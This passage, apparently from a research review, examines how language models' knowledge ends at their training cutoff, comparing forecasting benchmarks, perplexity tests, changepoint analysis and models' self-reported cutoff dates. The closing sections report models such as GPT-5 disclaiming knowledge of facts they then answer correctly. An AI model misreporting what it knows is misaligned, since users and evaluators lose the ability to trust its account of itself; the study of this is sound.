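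The control questions are an imperfect match because the researchers took them from documents outside the most changeable topics, and those documents may be easier. The size of the drop is therefore less certain than its occurrence in nearly every model.

### When the test asks for a forecast

Two other tests cover longer stretches of time by asking models to predict events. A question might be which streaming service will show a certain film by May 2024. If the model's training data include the outcome, it can recall the answer. If the event came after the cutoff, the model has to work out what is likely. Accuracy on later events depends on how predictable they were, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model knows 60% of the answers.

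FreshBench, a test by Zhu and colleagues, uses questions from Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website. One question is about President Biden's approval rating on a given day, and the answer choices are ranges 2 points wide. The accuracy of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 66% on questions from before its release to 40% on later ones. This is a drop of 26 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 39.39% decline relative to the starting score.

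They call this loss "temporal degeneration" and conclude that powerful models degrade faster than weak ones. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 probably scored 66% partly because it remembered outcomes, and it lost that advantage on new events. Llama-2-7B scored only 27% before its release, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and its later scores ranged from 18% to 33%.

FreshBench treats a model's release date as its training cutoff. It therefore counts events between the true cutoff and the release as pre-cutoff, which lowers the pre-cutoff score and makes the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is.

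Dai and colleagues' test, Daily Oracle, is much larger. Language models wrote its questions from six news articles a day, taken from CBS, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR. The version in the paper has 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions on events from January 2020 to December 2024. Averaged over eight models, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on the true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. The paper reports declines of 21.55% and 11.33%, which again are relative and equal 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points.

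Some of the drop comes from models refusing to answer more often. The researchers told the models not to refuse and counted refusals as wrong. Mixtral-8x7B refused so often that its true-or-false score fell to 36% in 2024, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The average true-or-false score is 11.9 points lower for 2024 than for 2020, or 9.5 points lower without the two Mistral models.

Dai and colleagues then tried retrieval, giving each model the five news articles that best matched the question, each limited to 512 words and published before the event. They also varied how recent the articles could be. More recent articles helped Mixtral-8x7B, whose refusal rate also fell from 14–28% to 3–15%. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles older than its cutoff than with no articles, but it improved considerably with later ones. Both models' accuracy still declined over the years,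 whatever the date limit on the articles.

In a third version, the models received the article that contained the answer, so they had only to read it, not forecast. Their scores approached 90%, but most still did worse on later articles. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated internal representations, meaning roughly that the models are less familiar with the language of recent news, and conclude that retrieval can't replace further training.

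The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model may already know the answers to many older questions and get them right even when it misreads the article, whereas it relies entirely on the article for newer ones. The newer questions may also be harder, since the test doesn't hold difficulty constant and the researchers changed the models that wrote the questions in autumn 2024.

### A slope before the cutoff and a step at it

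Accuracy often starts to fall well before the cutoff. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on Daily Oracle, in percent, for the five models whose cutoffs Dai and colleagues list:

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
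| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | 47.9 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 43.3 |

All five models did worse on events of 2022 than on events of 2021. The four whose training data ran past the end of 2022 lost between 3.4 and 3.9 points, while GPT-3.5, which had no data from 2022, lost 6.0. Only about 2 of the 6 points it lost therefore look like an effect of its cutoff. The rest comes from something that affected every model, either harder questions or thinner coverage of recent events.

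Thin coverage of recent events is a plausible explanation, because people keep writing about an election or a court case for years. Training data that end three months after the event contain little beyond the first reports. Dai and colleagues add that many collections of training text may contain more text from before September 2021 than from later, and that more websites began to block data collection after ChatGPT appeared.

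FreshBench results show a similar pattern over a longer period. Of 30 models, 21 were significantly more accurate on questions from 60 to 80 months before release than on those from the last 20 months. The questions may have changed over those years, so this is weaker evidence than the Daily Oracle comparison, where all the models answered the same questions.

The clearest drop at the cutoff is in GPT-4's multiple-choice score, which fell by 10.4 points between 2022 and 2023. The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data covered all of 2023, fell by 5.0 points over the same period. Dai and colleagues describe a general pattern of slow decline before the cutoff and rapid decline after it, but their yearly rates only partly support this. Across five models and two question formats, the decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons. On true-or-false questions, GPT-4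 declined more slowly after its cutoff than before.

Averaging makes a sudden drop in accuracy harder to see. Dai and colleagues plot a five-month moving average, which makes a sudden 10-point drop look like a decline of 2 points a month for five months. Averaging over models with different cutoffs smooths the curve further. LLMLagBench plots each model separately and finds abrupt drops.

Accuracy may not keep falling after the initial drop. GPT-4's scores on FreshBench in the five two-month periods after its release were 45%, 39%, 36%, 47% and 43%, with no clear trend. This makes sense for events, because a model's training data contains no reports of what happened after its cutoff, whether two months after or ten. The model may still predict nearer events somewhat better. On facts that change, however, accuracy keeps falling as more of the model's old answers go out of date.

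### Rewording the same questions

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that the drop in scores on questions published after the cutoff can shrink or disappear when a language model rewrites the questions, even though the source material stays the same. This challenges how researchers often interpret the drop, which is as a sign of contamination, meaning that earlier test questions leaked into the training data and the model memorised them.

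Their largest experiment used physics and mathematics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. A language model turned theorems from these papers into 1,643 multi-step reasoning problems. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. The researchers also blanked out words in the abstracts of such papers and asked models to fill them in. Accuracy on these items was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff for three models and 3.5 to 5.3 points lower for three others.

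They then looked for an explanation in a model whose training data are public, using a method that estimates how much each training document contributes to an answer. For 40 papers known to be in the data, the source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in items but only 17.5% of the rewritten problems. The original wording seems to trigger recall of the source text more reliably than new wording does. The sample is small, and the test covered only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

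These experiments provide little evidence about office holders or news, because a model can't derive facts such as who won last month's election. A capable model can derive the answer to a mathematics problem without having read the paper, so there is no reason to expect a large drop at the cutoff on such problems.

A further experiment comes closer to factual recall. Zhang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's dated lists of current events and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, reword each question while leaving the options and the answer unchanged. The figures are accuracy after the cutoff minus accuracy before it, in percentage points:

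| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | +2.60 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | +3.85 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | +2.03 |

GPT-4's result changed sign, but both figures are small, and Zhang and colleagues report them without margins of error. With 1,000 questions on each side of the cutoff and accuracy around 60%, chance alone would give a margin of about ±4 points. About two thirds of the drop remained for GPT-4o-mini, the newest of the three models.

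Multiple choice also makes any drop look smaller. By the formula for guessing, if the chance of a correct guess, c, is the same before and after the cutoff, a change in the share of known answers, k, changes accuracy by

Δa = (1 − c) × Δk.

With four options and random guessing, GPT-4o-mini's 7.6-point drop in accuracy would correspond to a loss of about 10 points in factual knowledge. If the model can usually rule out two options, the loss would be about 15 points. The factor (1 − c) can't turn a loss into a gain, so if GPT-4's reversal is real, rewording must have changed either how much of its earlier knowledge the model could use or how easy the later questions were to guess.

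The published gaps aren't enough to tell whether the new wording made earlier events harder to recall or later answers easier to guess. If it made earlier events harder to recall, the original questions overstated how reliably the model knew them. Later answers may have become easier to guess because o4-mini's own knowledge runs to June 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, so it may have known about some of the later events and put hints into the questions. All three tested models are also old by now, and the gaps might differ in current ones.

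A language model also wrote all of TiEBe's questions, and the models tested had to write their answers instead of choosing them. Accuracy still dropped on questions about 2023–2025, and GPT-4.1 had a far larger lead over GPT-4o on those years than on earlier ones. Rewording a question can change how well a model recalls something it has read, but it can't help with an event the model never read about, unless the new wording gives the answer away. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact size of a drop, especially a small one on a multiple-choice test, but it gives little reason to doubt that recall of events falls after the cutoff.

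## How to find the date at which a model's knowledge ends

Researchers need a cutoff date before they can measure a drop at the cutoff. They can use the date the developer states, but a model's knowledge can end six months or more before it, and some developers state no date. So researchers also estimate the date from the model's behaviour. They check which dated version of a document the model predicts best, or they ask it about dated events and look for the date at which its answers start to fail.

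### What developers publish

Developers usually state a model's cutoff in its model card, a document that describes how they built and tested the model, or in their documentation for programmers. The table takes these dates from two papers. The dates for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 come from *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), a test of how far models draw on later events when asked about a past date. The rest come from *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models can rediscover the ideas in research papers.

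| Model | Developer | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | January 2026 (reliable knowledge) |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | July 2025 (training data) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | about May 2025 (data collection) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | June 2024 |
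| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | none |

These dates don't all mean the same thing. Anthropic's date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 marks the end of the training data, while its date for Claude Sonnet 5 marks the end of the model's reliable knowledge. DeepSeek's date comes from its public summary of training content, which gives about May 2025 as the latest collection date for some of the data. A user can't infer from that date how well the model knows the months before it. Jia counts DeepSeek among the developers that publish no official date, so whether a company appears to disclose a cutoff can depend on which document one reads.

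Sources sometimes disagree about the cutoff date a developer has published. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, Gao and colleagues cite the model card and give June 2024, while Pęzik and colleagues list July 2024. They also found two dates for AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, five months apart, in different documents. Companies also revise their documentation, so Jia records the day of reading next to each stated date.

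The right date depends on what it is used for. Gao and colleagues needed research papers that none of their six models could have seen, so they used only papers that first appeared after 31 August 2025, later than every cutoff on their list. For that purpose, the end of the training data is the safe choice. Someone who wants to know which answers to trust needs the date at which good coverage ends, and for most models the only way to find that date is to measure it.

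### Comparing dated versions of the same document

Cheng and colleagues use perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model that learned the March 2020 version of a Wikipedia article should predict that version slightly better than the versions from 2018 or 2022.

The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of every version. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5% because a page that turns into a redirect for a month can distort the average. They rescaled each model's monthly averages so the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. The month with the value 0 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

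Suppose the average perplexity is 12.4 for versions from January 2019, 12.0 for January 2020, 12.2 for January 2021 and 12.8 for January 2022. The effective cutoff is January 2020, the date with the lowest perplexity. Subtracting the minimum, 12.0, and dividing by the range, 0.8, gives 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 1. This rescaling doesn't change the date of the minimum, but it lets researchers plot models side by side whose raw perplexities aren't comparable. In real data the minimum is often shallow, and Cheng and colleagues advise treating the result as a spread of dates rather than a single month.

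News articles don't have monthly versions, so for the *New York Times* the researchers used 500 different articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020 and looked for a rise in perplexity instead of a minimum. The models they tested have web data that end in 2020, and perplexity rose early that year, as expected.

The Wikipedia results were less consistent. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were all trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and all three fit the versions from that month best. RedPajama includes a March 2023 copy, yet the model trained on it fits versions from mid-2019 best, almost four years earlier.

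Because these training data are public, Cheng and colleagues could search them for the reason. They looked for texts resembling the 5,000 articles and matched each text to the closest monthly version. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia texts were versions from before 2023.

Many of the old versions come from newer web crawls. Most developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages. A crawl from 2023 contains pages that nobody has edited for years and copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and Cheng and colleagues found versions in it going back to 2016. The makers of FalconRW, another open model, removed every page on Wikipedia's own site from their data, but their model still fits versions from around January 2020 best because it learned the articles from copies on other sites.

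The other cause is that the programs developers use to delete repeated text before training miss copies that differ slightly. In C4, a widely used collection from an April 2019 web crawl, the researchers found two pages that differed only in their spacing and other pairs that differed only in their citation numbers. The training data therefore contains several copies of old versions but typically only one copy of the newest.

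A comparison of two Pythia models supports this explanation. The first was trained on the Pile, which deliberately includes the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and it had a sharp minimum at that date. The second was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. It lacked the sharp minimum, and its best fit was to an earlier date, because removing duplicates took out the deliberate repeats of the newest version but left the slightly different older ones in place.

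The result doesn't depend much on the size of the model or the number of articles tested. Pythia models from 460 million to 12 billion parameters reached their minimum at the same date, and 100 articles gave about the same answer as 5,000.

But like any perplexity test, the method doesn't work on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available, and the models in the study are now old. Also, the version a model predicts best may not be the latest one it has learned. The mid-2019 effective cutoff of RedPajama's model shows that old text dominates what it learned from Wikipedia, but the model was also trained on the March 2023 text and may be able to answer questions from it.

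### A model with a cutoff of 1913

Researchers can check such methods on a model whose cutoff they chose themselves. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They gave it descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines, each with its year. For each description they measured bits per byte, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives the description, divided by the description's length in bytes. Like perplexity, it is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

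TypewriterLM's surprise, averaged by decade, begins to rise around 1913 and is higher overall for events after that year. The other historical models compared show a similar rise around their own cutoffs. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, surprise stays about level and falls slightly for recent events.

The measure therefore finds the approximate period of the cutoff, but not the exact year. Surprise starts to rise shortly before the cutoff, possibly because most of the training text dates from the 19th century and little covers the last years before 1913. Wikipedia also describes events in modern English, so some of the surprise at later events may come from unfamiliar words rather than unknown facts.

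Direct questions give a clearer boundary. One version of TypewriterLM, trained further to follow instructions, correctly explained and dated about 36 of 576 events from before its cutoff (6.2%) and about one of 1,168 later events (0.1%). When the graders ignored the year, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. Accuracy was low even for events before the cutoff, but it fell almost to zero for later ones.

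Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of long-running serials. The library data listed these volumes under the year their series began. This made new text look old, the opposite of the error in Common Crawl, where the crawl date makes old text look new. A developer who derives a stated cutoff from such dates can therefore set it too early or too late.

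### Dated questions and changepoints

LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues, needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models too. DeepSeek-V3 drafted about 8,400 questions from roughly 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers then picked the final 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They rejected, for example, a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the festival always falls on 5 May.

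DeepSeek-V3 also scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how closely it matches the stored answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human graders (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

In order of date, a model's scores form a long series of 0s, 1s and 2s. Pęzik and colleagues search this series for changepoints, the dates at which its average level shifts, with an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). In its usual form for shifts in the average, PELT divides the series into segments so as to minimise

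total squared error within the segments + penalty × number of splits.

The penalty is needed because every additional split lowers the squared error a little, even when nothing has really changed.

For example, the eight scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 have a mean of 1, and their squared distances from it add up to 6. If PELT splits the series in the middle, the first half has a mean of 1.75 and the second a mean of 0.25. The scores' squared distances from their own half's mean add up to 0.75 in each half, or 1.5 in total. The split reduces the total by 4.5, so it is worth making if the penalty is below 4.5. Every other single split reduces the total by less.

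PELT stops after this split if the penalty is 1, but with a penalty of 0.3 it would also isolate the two stray 1s and report five changepoints instead of one. The number of changepoints therefore depends partly on the penalty the researchers choose, and a small shift is less reliable than a large one.

The table combines results from the 2025 paper with results for newer models from Pęzik and colleagues' public online leaderboard. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Large appear only on the leaderboard.

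| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected changepoints |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | June 2024, October 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 |
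| GPT-OSS-120B | June or July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | none | February 2023, September 2024 |

In the simplest case, Grok-4, the average score stayed near 1.7 from 2021 until late 2024, then fell within weeks at the cutoff date given by its developer, xAI. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its last drop is a month from Anthropic's stated cutoff, but a user who knew only that date wouldn't expect weaker answers about 2023 and 2024.

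For GPT-OSS-120B, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, nine or ten months before the stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that the model's reliable knowledge ends there. The monthly leaderboard scores decline more gradually, averaging 0.79 for 2022, 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. Although the largest drop is in September 2023, the model may have learned a little about early 2024. Lucky guesses also earn points, so the later scores don't prove that it did.

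The cutoffs of small models are harder to find. Meta states the same cutoff for both sizes of Llama 3.1 that Pęzik and colleagues tested, but the last changepoint is in September 2023 for the larger model and March 2023 for the smaller one. For Google's Gemma 3, it is in May 2024 for the larger model and January 2024 for the smaller one. A small model recalls so few events that thin coverage of the final months may not show up in its scores. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 0.04 out of 2 and had no changepoint. In the perplexity test, however, model size made no difference to the date.

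The dates can also differ between versions of the results. The changepoint for GPT-OSS-120B is August 2023 on the leaderboard and September in the paper. For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, it is September on the leaderboard and July in the paper. Differences of a month or two therefore mean little, at least for weaker models.

Just over half the questions come from two British newspapers, *The Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, and all the sources are British or American. The estimates therefore describe knowledge of English-language general news and may not hold for sport in Brazil or changes to a software library. A model that declines to answer questions about events after a certain date will also show a drop at that date, even if its training data continue past it. The questions end in October 2025, so the test can't yet find the cutoff of a model whose knowledge extends into 2026.

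### What an early drop might mean

Pęzik and colleagues suspect that separate training phases cause the early drops. If so, Anthropic might have first pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 on text up to early 2023 and then selectively added more recent text.

The paper's own results give reason to doubt this. For 14 of its 35 models, one changepoint falls in February 2023, and for another five it falls in January or March. The 14 models come from nine developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Moonshot. So many companies are unlikely to have independently ended a training phase in the same month.

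A shared cause is more likely, and the questions are one candidate. This is an inference from the monthly scores on the leaderboard rather than a finding of Pęzik and colleagues. Many models do badly in the same months:

| Model | July 2021 | August 2021 | September 2021 | February 2023 | March 2023 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.69 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.11 | 1.54 |
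| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.43 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 1.07 | 1.14 |

A training phase that ended in August 2021 can't explain why scores recovered in September. There are only about 30 questions a month, so a few obscure ones are enough to cause such a dip. The dip in March 2023 looks similar, but some models' scores didn't fully recover.

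Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, because all the models answered the same ones. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.31 for 2022 to 1.03 for 2023, while DeepSeek-V3.1's went from 1.15 to 1.16 and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed near 1.8. If the questions had become permanently harder, DeepSeek's scores should have fallen too, since they were well below the maximum and had room to fall.

Some models therefore seem to know less about events after 2022. This may be because their training data contain little about recent events, which may also explain the early declines on Daily Oracle. Another possible reason is that developers used the same public collections. According to Cheng and colleagues, the web data in RedPajama end in January 2023 and the web data behind Falcon end in February 2023, but there is no evidence that the commercial models in the table were trained on either.

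The early changepoints probably have two causes. Coverage gets thinner after 2022 for many models, and a cluster of hard questions in March 2023 then moves the detected changepoint to about the same date for all of them. If so, an early changepoint is a sign of weaker coverage, but we can't use its exact month to tell when a developer ended a training phase.

A second changepoint can also be a side effect of the algorithm, PELT, which fits a series of level steps to the scores. GPT-5's average score fell from 1.86 in May 2024 to 0.91 in July, 0.51 in September and 0.03 in December, and PELT splits this decline into two drops, in June and October. Claude Opus 4.5's first drop, in August 2022, was only from about 1.6 to 1.4, while its drop in 2025 was to nearly zero. The final large drop is the better estimate of when a model's knowledge ends.

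### Recall of market outcomes

Jia measured the cutoff for one use, reasoning about economic data from a known month. The cutoff matters to people who test trading strategies on past data, because a model that has memorized what the market did next will appear to forecast well.

The test covers the 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026. For each month, Jia gives the model only the date and asks 20 times for the market outcome that followed, using a setting that lets the answers vary. The model's effective cutoff is the last month for which it claims to recall an outcome in at least 3 of the 20 answers (more than 10%).

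A model that guesses freely would never appear to have a cutoff. Jia therefore accepts an estimate only if the outcomes a model gives for earlier months are right more often than chance. Three small Llama models failed this check, with 43%, 48% and 50% correct, while Llama 3.1 70B passed with 68%. That left 12 of 15 models, with cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of them have an official date for comparison:

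| Model | Stated cutoff | Estimated cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 (reliable knowledge) | October 2025 | 3 months earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | 6 months earlier |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 month later |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge) | October 2024 | 4 months earlier |
| Gemini 2.5, two models | January 2025 | May and June 2024 | 7 to 8 months earlier |
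| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | none |

Even the cautious dates Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge are later than Jia's estimates. But Jia's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is July 2025, two months after the collection date in DeepSeek's summary. A model's answers can't reflect outcomes that its data don't contain, so either DeepSeek used some later text or the estimate is slightly too late.

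Most of the estimates change little when Jia changes the rule. Moving the threshold between 5% and 20% shifted the date by at most one month for 9 of the 12 models, but by nine months for Kimi-K2.6. Asking 40 times instead of 20 changed the date by at most a month for the three models Jia checked. Letting the answers vary less moved one model's date by four months.

The date this test gives depends on when a model stops offering outcomes, correct or not, so it is closer to the limit of what the model will claim than to the limit of what it knows. A cautious model may stop before its knowledge runs out, which could explain some of the early dates. The accuracy check is also not very demanding, because stock markets rise more often than they fall, and a model could beat 50% over this period just by favouring rises.

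The results for Gemini 2.5 are still convincing, because a very different test supports them. Pęzik and colleagues used general news and put Gemini 2.5 Flash's last changepoint in June 2024, within a month of Jia's estimate. Google's stated date of January 2025 is about seven months too late as a guide to what the model can recall. The two tests agree less closely for Llama 3.1 70B, with September 2023 for news and December 2023 for markets.

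Using one cutoff date for every model can lead to wrong conclusions. In another of Jia's tests, a model sees undated economic data and has to work out when they are from. The test included a period that began in February 2025 and was supposed to fall after every model's cutoff. One model dated 11 of 16 months in this period correctly. Jia estimates that 9 of the period's 17 months came before this model's cutoff, so it could have remembered those months rather than inferred their dates. In the months after its cutoff, it got 3 out of 8 right.

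## Whether models know their own cutoff

Asking a model for its cutoff is the easiest way to find it, but this works only for some models. Others give a date that is years too early. Models also give wrong answers about whether they have learned individual facts. GPT-5 will respond that it doesn't know a past share price and then pick the right one from a list, which is a problem for anyone testing its forecasts on past events.

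### Asking for the date

Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models for their cutoffs and compared the answers with the developers' dates and with the dates when LLMLagBench detects a drop in each model's knowledge of the news. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff | Last detected drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
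| GPT-4o-mini | October 2021 | October 2023 | September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | October 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | December 2023 | none | July 2024 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | November 2024 | none | July 2024 |

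Grok-4's self-reported date comes from the paper's table. The paper's text gives November 2023 instead.

GPT-4o's answer agrees with both the detected drop in its news knowledge and OpenAI's date. GPT-OSS-120B's answer is two years earlier than the drop and almost three years earlier than OpenAI's date. Claude Sonnet 4's answer is eight months earlier than the drop and eleven months earlier than the end of its training data, which Anthropic's help page puts in March 2025.

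Of the 23 models whose developers state a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same month and none gave a later date. Nine were more than a year early. A self-reported cutoff can also be later than a model's measured knowledge suggests. Llama-3.1-8B gives the same date as Meta, which is nine months after the model's knowledge of the news drops.

The cutoff date a model gives may have little to do with how it answers questions. GPT-OSS-120B gives its cutoff as September 2021, but it declined only 5.9% of questions about events from January 2021 to September 2023, most of which happened after that date.

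ChatGPT had the opposite problem in October 2023. ZDNET's *ChatGPT seems to be confused about when its knowledge ends* describes a version that gave January 2022 as its cutoff but couldn't name the winner of a beauty pageant held in December 2021. It wrongly explained that the pageant took place after January 2022. ChatGPT with GPT-4 gave other users a cutoff of September 2023, then failed questions about events from months that cutoff should have covered.

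### Where the date might come from

A model has no record of its own training. Developers usually announce a cutoff after they have collected the training text, so that text is unlikely to contain the announcement, and the date has to come from another source.

The best-documented source of a model's answer about its cutoff is the prompt. A chat template is code that formats a conversation as the model's input, and it can add lines that the user never sees. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that the templates of many open models insert the current date, and that those of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B also state a knowledge cutoff. All four Meta models in LLMLagBench gave exactly Meta's date, which they could have copied if their input included such a line.

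A date in the prompt can also change which events a model will discuss. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example in which GPT-4o, asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When a system prompt put its cutoff in November 2023, a month later than OpenAI's date, the model repeated the November cutoff and correctly said the two had met on 15 November. The parameters were the same both times, so the date in the prompt was enough to change the answer. The correct answer doesn't prove that the training data ran into November, because in October the press had already discussed a possible visit and the model could have guessed the day.

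Developers may also teach a model a cutoff date during post-training. The two Mistral models in the table both show drops in February 2023 and July 2024, but their self-reported cutoffs are eleven months apart. Something changed the reported date without noticeably changing their knowledge of the news. Post-training and a different prompt are both likely explanations, but there is no direct evidence for either.

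Another possibility is that models copy the date from older models' conversations. GPT-OSS-120B's answer, September 2021, was ChatGPT's original cutoff, according to ZDNET. OpenChat 3.5 also gave that date, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. Five models from other developers (Grok-3, Grok-4, Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Ministral 8B) gave October 2023, which is GPT-4o's cutoff. Chat logs with these dates are common on the web, and developers may also train models on the output of older ones.

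This remains conjecture. The table by Pęzik and colleagues shows the matches, but nobody has traced a self-report to a particular training document. For GPT-OSS-120B, the paper suggests either very cautious post-training or a poor ability to assess its own data, but it doesn't test either explanation.

A model might also estimate its cutoff from its training text. Because that text covers the final months thinly, a model that relied on the amount of text would place its cutoff too early. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers a model's implied date without asking for it. It prompts the model with "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and measures how likely the model is to continue in the past, present or future tense. Across 13 models, the present year implied by the tenses was an average of 0.85 years from the training cutoff. The perplexity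 method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years for the same models.

Pretraining therefore seems to give models a roughly correct sense of the year. Thin coverage could explain an error of several months, such as Claude Sonnet 4's, but it explains GPT-OSS-120B's error poorly. However, the models in that experiment include small, older ones such as Pythia, and a model may not use this implied year when asked for its cutoff.

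### Claims about individual facts

Even a correct cutoff date wouldn't tell a user which facts a model knows. Qian and colleagues therefore compared models' answers with the models' own claims, fact by fact. Their test, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026. There are 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 facts about whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or kept its interest rate. The correct answer is always the figure as first published, even if it was later revised.

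Each model gets four separate prompts per fact:

1. The first asks only for the value. For US inflation in June 2023, the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.
2. The second asks the model to recall the value and offers each option twice, as a known value and as a best guess.
3. The third asks for a prediction instead, with similar pairs of options.
4. The fourth repeats the third but tells the model to answer as of the end of the previous month.

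A model could do well on such questions without remembering anything. Repeating the previous month's value gives the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues leave those out when they measure knowledge, which leaves 1,007. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months. To stop a model from scoring 78% by always choosing "unchanged", they compute accuracy separately for rises, cuts and no change and then average the three. The expected score from guessing on the remaining 1,340 facts is

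(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27.

GPT-5 answered 76% of these 1,340 controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts. Qian and colleagues conclude that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o know more than they claim to. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the two percentages cover different sets of facts and some of the correct answers are lucky guesses.

The paper's other results make it possible to adjust for both. The estimated recall in the table is corrected for guessing as before, with c = 0.27. The claim rate for the controlled facts comes from the published share of facts that each model disclaimed. All figures in the table are percentages.

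| Model | Correct, controlled facts | Estimated recall, controlled facts | Claims to know, all facts | Claims to know, controlled facts | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 67 | 38 | 45 | 95 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 37 | 28 | 36 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 32 | 20 | 29 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43 | 22 | 48 | 52 | 58 | 29 |

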